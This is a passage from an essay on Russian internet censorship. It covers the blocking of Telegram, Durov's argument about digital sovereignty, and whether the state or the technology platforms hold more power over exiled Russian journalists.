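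Russia turned against Telegram as well. Kolomychenko (2026) traces the change in *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?*, and in July 2026 Russia issued its own warrant for Durov. The title of Martynov's Saturday video programme on 6 December 2025 quoted a remark that the authorities apparently wanted to finish building the "Cheburnet" by the end of the year. The word is a joking name for a closed Russian internet, after the Soviet cartoon creature Cheburashka. In February 2026 he discussed the blocking of Telegram in *Как блокируют Telegram, что с сыном Кадырова, почему мычит Центробанк* (2026) ("How they are blocking Telegram, what's up with Kadyrov's son, why the Central Bank is mooing"). In 2022 he had stressed how many Russians got past the blocks. The later titles suggest that he had become more worried about the state closing the remaining routes, though titles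 alone are weak evidence of this.

Durov argues that the blocks defeat their purpose. Meduza's *Telegram founder Pavel Durov says Russia's Internet crackdown has pushed 'digital sovereignty'* (2026) reports that he wrote in June 2026 that the people who could build a Russian operating system for phones were leaving "in droves" because the internet there was broken. As long as Russians use iPhones and Android phones, he said, the United States can spy on and censor any app on them, including Russian ones. He has an obvious interest in stopping the blocks, and his claim that the US government has secret ways into these phones needs evidence. His point about the app stores needs less evidence, since Apple and Google removed an app throughout Russia in 2021, though they did it for the Russian government.

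### Who has the greater power?

Roman Dobrokhotov is the founder of The Insider, which investigates Russian intelligence operations. In GIJN's *How Tech Platforms Are Suffocating Watchdog Journalism in Russia*, he says that censorship by the big technology companies has proved stronger than the Kremlin's. This sounds odd, since his country drove its independent journalists into exile.

A newspaper editor can have good reason to complain mainly about a technology company even when the state has done most of the damage. Suppose his paper has a million readers in Russia. The state blocks its site, and 800,000 of them give up. A search engine then ranks the paper lower, and half of the remaining 200,000 stop finding it. The paper has lost eight times as many readers to the block as to the lower ranking, but a change at the search engine could double the 100,000 it has left. The editor can also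 write to the search engine with some hope of an answer, which he can't do with Roskomnadzor.

So Dobrokhotov may be right about what hurts an exiled editor most from day to day but wrong about who has more power over speech in Russia. The state can imprison people there, frighten their readers and block a service, none of which a platform can do to the state. It can also arrange for a service to have a new owner. The companies' main advantage is that they can leave, which gives the state less to threaten them with. Russia could put pressure on Google in 2021 through its employees in Moscow. Once Russia has also blocked YouTube completely, it will have very little leverage left over the company.

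Martynov seems closer to those who think the state is stronger than the platforms, though this is an inference from his lecture, which didn't discuss the companies. He is as exposed to the platforms as Dobrokhotov is, but he explained the dictatorship by the destruction of institutions outside the government's control to which people could appeal, namely a free press, human-rights groups and a parliament with a real opposition. His former editor-in-chief, Dmitry Muratov, puts more hope in the companies' engineers. "Today, free speech is a technology," he has said. Better engineering could get Martynov's articles to more people in Russia, but it wouldn't help a journalist who wants to write about Kherson under his own name.
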